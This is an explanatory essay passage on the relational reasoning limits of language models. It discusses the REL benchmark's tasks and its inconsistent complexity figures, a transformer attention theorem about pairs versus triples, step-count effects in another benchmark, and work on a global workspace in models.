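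Researchers can add a word for a concept to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. The training data are prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. In two experiments, researchers used this method to teach human concepts to a Gemma model. One word stood for meeting a length requirement. Gemma never met the tested requirements without the word, but met them much more often with it. The other word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without this word, Gemma usually said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Adding the word to the prompt raised this chance considerably.

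In a third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma rated its own responses, and they trained a word on the contrast between the best and worst rated. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to responses requested with an extreme degree of the quality this word named, and 3.2 to responses requested with the opposite. The word therefore tracked something about Gemma's preferences, though the difference was modest.

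But the word's meaning was in a vector that only the model could use. People saw a string of letters and learned about the concept by reading the responses. When asked for a tiramisu recipe with the quality the word named, Gemma answered effusively. When asked for the opposite, it refused, and refusals were among the responses it often rated lowest. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept does not amount to understanding it. They add that people can learn a concept only if it is close enough to what they already know, and cite the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess. Those players had no names for the concepts, though names might have helped them discuss the concepts afterwards.

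A new word for the bank's direction would be useful in the same limited way. Loan officers could use it to ask for applicants with high readings, change two attributes at a time and discuss the results without assuming that the direction represents what they mean by risk. Five yes-or-no attributes give 32 cases, so the officers could check them all and find the rule, but 30 attributes would give more than a billion, and they would have to guess which ones to try.

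## How many variables language models relate at once

The loan officers might ask a language model for help with their 30 attributes. If a model with thousands of activations per token could also relate thousands of variables at once, it might find rules too complicated for any person. A layer's width doesn't show how many variables a model can relate, so researchers have to test it. One such test is REL, a benchmark that researchers at Harvard and the Broad Institute presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Accuracy on REL drops sharply as the problems involve more things, but most of the problems don't require a model to relate all those things at once.

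### REL's tasks and results

REL covers algebra, biology and chemistry, and its main results are for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. The algebra problems adapt Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* uses numbers instead. One grid has the rows "723, 38, 761", "152, 204, 356" and "233, 279, ?". The third number in each row is the sum of the other two, so the answer is 512. The model chooses from eight options, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

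Other grids are larger or have a third dimension, like a stack of square sheets. *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, by Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, gives average scores for each rule. The ranges below run from the worst of the three models to the best, and *n* is the number of columns (up to 30).

| Rule | Complexity in REL | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | 100% |
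| Each entry is the previous one plus a fixed amount | 2 | 97–99% |
| Every row has the same *n* numbers in a different order | *n* | 54–80% |
| The last entry is the others, each added or subtracted | *n* | 17–28% |
| Each entry is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 72–79% |
| Each entry is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 51–59% |
| Each entry is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | 11–12% |

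The biology problems concern homoplasy, in which distantly related species or groups (taxa) share a feature they did not inherit from a common ancestor. The model receives DNA sequences and a family tree. It has to say whether distant taxa share a stretch of DNA, and list all the taxa that do. REL defines complexity as the number of these taxa. The three models' average accuracy fell from 35% with 4 taxa to 1% with 25.

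Fesser and colleagues checked whether other features of the problems, such as prompt length or the share of each sequence that the common stretch takes up, could explain this. The number of taxa accounted for 24% of the explainable variance in Claude's accuracy, 32% in Gemini's and 44% in GPT-5.2's. The next strongest factor accounted for 6% to 17%.

The chemistry problems come in three main kinds. In the first, the model decides whether all the molecules in a list have the same molecular formula. In the second, it finds the largest structure they all contain. In the third, it sees some of the molecules with a given formula and must supply the rest, 29 on average. REL gives the first two kinds a complexity of 2 and the third a higher value that grows with the number of molecules. Average scores were 65.7% on the first kind, 38.1% on the second and 26.0% on the third.

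Raising the models' reasoning limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens helped little. It added roughly 2 to 3 percentage points on two of the algebra tasks and changed the chemistry scores by 0.4% on average. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the models struggle because of the number of things they must bind together, not because they have too few reasoning steps.

### What REL's complexity figures count

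This conclusion depends on the complexity figures, and REL does not assign them consistently. It gives comparing molecular formulas a complexity of 2 because a model can check the molecules one after another. But it gives a row of *n* numbers a complexity of *n*, although anyone who knows which numbers to add and which to subtract can keep a running total and relate three variables at a time. If a step-by-step method lowers the count for molecules, it should lower the count for numbers too.

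REL also counts the outcome in some tasks but not in others. In the row sum, *n* − 1 numbers determine the last one, and the complexity of *n* includes that last number. The sum of four earlier entries has a complexity of 4, which excludes the result.

The neighbourhood task, on which all three models did about as well as guessing, is the hardest to interpret. Its complexity of 6 matches the six neighbours of an entry in a three-dimensional grid, but the formula in the paper's appendix adds up only the four neighbours on the same sheet. The sheets typically have three rows and three columns, and their edges wrap around, so those four neighbours are the rest of the entry's row and the rest of its column. Three times any entry therefore equals its row total plus its column total, modulo 7. It follows that

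top left = top middle + middle left − centre (modulo 7),

and the same holds for any other two rows and columns. If the grids follow the appendix, a solver who noticed this pattern could find the missing number from just three others. The models' failure would then show that they did not spot the rule, and it would say little about whether they can relate seven variables.

Finding the rule is also a large part of the other algebra tasks, since the sample prompts never state it. A signed row sum with nine columns has 256 possible patterns of plus and minus, and one with 30 columns has about 537 million. A solver can work out the signs from the complete rows, but this requires a long calculation with simultaneous equations. In the task where each row reorders the same numbers, Fesser and colleagues noticed that Claude would discuss several possible rules repeatedly, without choosing one, until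 it ran out of tokens. When it did choose a rule, it was usually the right one, and Claude then nearly always found the missing number. This is hard to reconcile with an inability to relate the numbers.

Accuracy can also fall sharply when the complexity stays the same. In a nine-column version of the reordering task, GPT-5.2 scored 91% when each entry had 5 digits and 36% when it had 20. On the molecular formulas, which have a complexity of 2, GPT-5.2 answered yes or no correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Fesser and colleagues treat the difficulty of working out what goes into each slot as a separate influence, which they call "operand complexity".

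### Why accuracy falls with the number of taxa

In the biology task, the relation among the taxa reduces to pairs, which weakens the task as evidence even though the models' accuracy closely follows the number of taxa. The program that generates the problems picks taxa that are all at least a certain distance apart on the tree and gives them the same stretch of DNA. One can check a proposed group by testing whether each pair of taxa shares the stretch and is far enough apart. The group passes if every pair does, so by the reduction test its effective complexity is two, whether it has 4 members or 25.

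The scoring explains much of the decline. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right taxa, so an answer that misses one scores the same as a random guess. If a model included each correct taxon independently with the same probability and never added a wrong one, that probability would have to be about 77% for it to get all four taxa right 35% of the time. At that rate, it would get all of 10 taxa right 7% of the time and all of 25 about 0.1% of the time. The models averaged 13% and 1%, so their accuracy fell no faster than it would have if each taxon were a separate problem of constant difficulty.

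Gemini's errors fit this explanation, since it often found part of the group and missed the rest. GPT-5.2 instead tended to choose taxa with higher numbers in the list, regardless of the evidence. Instructions that divided the task into steps raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with 4 taxa and from 15% to 25% with 10, but made no difference with 25. Fesser and colleagues take this as a sign that the models cannot keep many bindings in parallel. It could also mean that the models make too many small mistakes over a long task.

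The decline isn't monotonic either, although the paper describes it that way. The three models averaged 15% with 2 taxa, well below their score with 4. This is probably because the problems with 2 taxa include those where Fesser and colleagues varied other factors, for example by making the shared stretches very short.

### Interactions among mutations

A smaller task in REL comes closer to measuring how many variables a model can relate. It resembles the experiment in which academics matched bar graphs to descriptions of interactions. GPT-5.2 saw how well a protein worked with every combination of *k* mutations and chose the best description of how the mutations affect one another. For two mutations, the interaction is

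*f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither),

where *f* is the measured fitness. In one sample problem this is 0.57 − 1.75 − 1.25 + 2.40 = −0.03, in a table whose values span 1.83. The mutations therefore act almost independently. With three mutations, a similar formula with eight terms gives the part of the effect that depends on all three together, and no table of pairs contains that information.

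| Mutations | GPT-5.2's accuracy, by dataset | Guessing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 77–83% | 33% |
| 3 | 16–35% | 25% |
| 4 | 40–47% | 25% |
| 5 | 13–16% | 25% |
| 6 | 7–12% | 25% |

GPT-5.2's scores don't show a clear limit on how many interacting factors it can handle. It seemed to cope with two and fail at three, which the academics managed, but it did better with four mutations than with three. With five or six, it scored well below the roughly 25% expected from a model that couldn't detect the pattern and was guessing, so it must have favored particular wrong answers.

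One possible reason is that the benchmark ignores any interaction smaller than 12% of the range of values, and the sample prompt doesn't mention this. A model that used a different cut-off could do all the arithmetic correctly and still choose the wrong description. The descriptions also change with the number of mutations, and for five or more they cover only the strongest interactions. A fairer comparison would state the cut-off and give models and people the same tables.

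### The missing comparison with people and with width

Fesser and colleagues report no human scores for any task. Most people would presumably also fail to find 25 related taxa in a long DNA printout, at least in one sitting, so the low scores do not show that models relate fewer variables than people. Human scores are rare in this kind of research. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) includes some for a task about personal relationships, but only at the lowest of its four levels of complexity. At that level, people scored 50% to 91% across eight versions of the task, and five language models scored 65% to 100%.

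REL can't connect relational complexity with width either, because the widths of its three main models are unpublished. Fesser and colleagues also ran two open models on part of the algebra set, but these differ in far more than width. Llama 3.1-70B beat the much smaller Qwen3-4B throughout, though on the largest reordering grids they scored 14% and 10%, both close to guessing.

The results will also date quickly. The paper already includes a few runs with GPT-5.4, a successor to one of its main models. In the third chemistry task, GPT-5.4 had software for analysing molecules but found only about a tenth of the missing molecules, fewer than GPT-5.2 found without the software. When the problem showed fewer than 20 molecules, most of those GPT-5.4 listed were correct, so it seems to have stopped too early. The largest token limit in the comparison, 16,384, also seriously restricts models on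 tasks they could solve in many small steps.

### Pairs and triples in one layer of attention

Mathematical proofs can sometimes show what a network is unable to do, however well it is trained. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two problems about a list of *N* whole numbers. In the first, the network must determine, for each number, whether adding a number from the list can give a multiple of *M*. In the second, it must determine whether adding two numbers from the list can do so.

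A transformer searches for such matches using attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens. Each token has a query vector and a key vector. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on the product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, so each weight depends on one pair of tokens.

Pairs are cheap to find. Let *θ*ᵢ = 2π*x*ᵢ/*M*, which places the number *x*ᵢ on a circle. If the query is (cos *θ*ᵢ, sin *θ*ᵢ) and the key is (cos *θ*ⱼ, −sin *θ*ⱼ), their product is

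cos *θ*ᵢ cos *θ*ⱼ − sin *θ*ᵢ sin *θ*ⱼ = cos(*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ⱼ),

which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ is a multiple of *M*. This is the identity that Nanda's network used for modular addition. Multiplying the queries by a large constant makes the weight on every non-match negligible. A third coordinate lets the token attend to a blank one when the list contains no match. Three coordinates are therefore enough for lists of any length, provided that *M* grows no faster than some power of *N* and the network stores its numbers with enough precision.

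Triples are expensive. A layer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries and keys. Let *H* be the number of heads, *m* the number of coordinates each one uses, and *p* the number of bits per coordinate. Sanford and colleagues proved that for long enough lists, and *M* larger than *N*, one layer cannot solve the triple problem if

*mpH* ≤ *cN* / log log *N*,

where *c* is a fixed constant. Since log log *N* hardly grows at all, the layer's size has to increase almost in proportion to the length of the list. This is true even if the network can do unlimited computation on each token separately before and after the attention step.

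In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each have a set of whole numbers and want to know whether the sets overlap. The list begins with 0. Alice fills the first half of the rest by writing *i* for each number *i* in her set and 1 for each number that isn't. Bob fills the second half the same way, but writes *M* − *i* instead of *i*. Because 0 + *i* + (*M* − *i*) = *M*, the 0 belongs to a triple only if some *i* is in both sets. Mathematicians already knew that Alice and Bob must exchange at least one bit for every number that could be in the sets, which is (*N* − 1)/2 bits here. But each attention head adds up what it collects, so Alice can summarise her half of the list with *m* coordinates and a total weight per head. If the layer is small, these summaries contain too few bits to answer the question, so the layer can't solve the problem.

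Here the number of dimensions limits the search for a relation among three variables. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model would fail, because *c* is unspecified. It also covers only one layer, whereas Kimi K3 has 93. With two layers, the lists in the proof become easy. Because their first number is 0, the first layer can detect pairs that add up to *M* and the second can output whether there were any, with only a few coordinates in each. For arbitrary lists, Sanford and colleagues conjectured that adding layers would not be enough unless the network's size grew with the list, but they had only an informal argument.

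The theorem doesn't rule out a layer relating more than two variables. The hard part is finding three matching numbers among an enormous number of possible triples. If the positions to check are given, one layer can collect a number's neighbours, keep them in separate coordinates and pass them all to the next stage, which can compute any function of them. The number of coordinates needed grows in proportion to the number of neighbours times log *N*. The task is also easy when the other two numbers in a triple are adjacent in the list. In a kind of chunking, a first layer adds each adjacent pair, and a second treats each sum as a single number and looks for a match. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language often allows such shortcuts, for example because a subject, verb and object usually appear close together.

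They also describe a form of attention whose weights depend on three tokens at a time. It solves the triple problem with just five coordinates, but it has to compute a weight for every combination of three tokens. For 1,000 tokens, that means a billion weights, compared with a million in standard attention.

### Number of steps and number of variables

In many of REL's tasks, adding variables also adds steps, so we cannot separate their effects using the scores. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 and kept everything else the same. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek model, all old by the time the paper appeared. They had no access to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek-R1.

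In one task, the model tracks seven variables through a series of operations, such as setting one variable to the sum of two others, which relates three variables at once. Claude got 98% of the problems right with 5 operations and 55% with 50. Accuracy can fall this much just because there are more steps, without any step becoming more complex. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it should complete *N* steps with probability *p*ᴺ. The best fit for Claude was *p* = 0.987, which predicts 52% for 50 steps.

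In another task, ten agents form alliances and rivalries one at a time, and each new link implies others. If A is allied with B, and B with C, then A is allied with C. All five models failed almost completely beyond five updates, which might seem to show the effect of more complex relations. Claude got 35% right with five updates and 5% with ten, and more than half of its correct answers over the whole task followed from faulty reasoning. Chapra and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is poorly suited to such chains of implication, though they do not claim to have proved it.

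A simpler explanation is that one update in this task involves many steps. An alliance between a member of a group of three and a member of a group of four creates twelve allied pairs, and the model has to record them all. The fitted success rate for Claude was 86.3% per update. Eleven operations at 98.7% each, its rate in the task with seven variables, would give 87%. So the gap between the tasks need not mean that the alliances require Claude to relate more variables at once. (The comparison is rough, because the formula fits the alliance task badly. It predicts 48% for five updates and 23% for ten, both well above Claude's real scores.)

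The prompt also affected accuracy. With 15 updates, Claude got nothing right under the standard instructions or when it had to restate every agent's beliefs after each update, but it got 20% right when the prompt gave each agent a numbered slot. The slots did not change the relations among the agents, so some of the difficulty must have been in keeping track of the agents.

### Concepts held and variables related

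Anthropic has studied a different limit, which restricts the concepts a model can put into words and reason with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the observation that people can access only a small fraction of their brain activity at any moment. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), people can describe and control this part and use it for deliberate reasoning, but they don't notice the processing that keeps them upright. The idea comes from global neuronal workspace theory. Two of the theory's developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, have compared it with Anthropic's findings.

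Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the discovery as a reportable part of the model's activity, located in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary comes from outside Anthropic, but they discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

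The number of concepts that a workspace of this kind holds at once resembles Cowan's limit of three to five items in human memory more than it resembles relational complexity. A model might hold Paris, Madrid, Rome and Oslo in its workspace but find the northernmost by comparing only two latitudes at a time. The workspace could also hold just one concept, "high risk", whose value earlier layers have already worked out from an interaction among five attributes. The second case involves the more complex relation, although the workspace holds fewer concepts.

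Researchers could test how many concepts a model relates at once by changing the concepts inside the network, as they have done with the days of the week and the state containing Dallas. They would change two concepts separately and then together. If the combined effect on the answer differed from the sum of the separate effects, the two would interact. The same test would extend to three or more concepts. Researchers would have to measure the effects before any final yes-or-no threshold, because a threshold can create an interaction by itself, as in a majority vote.
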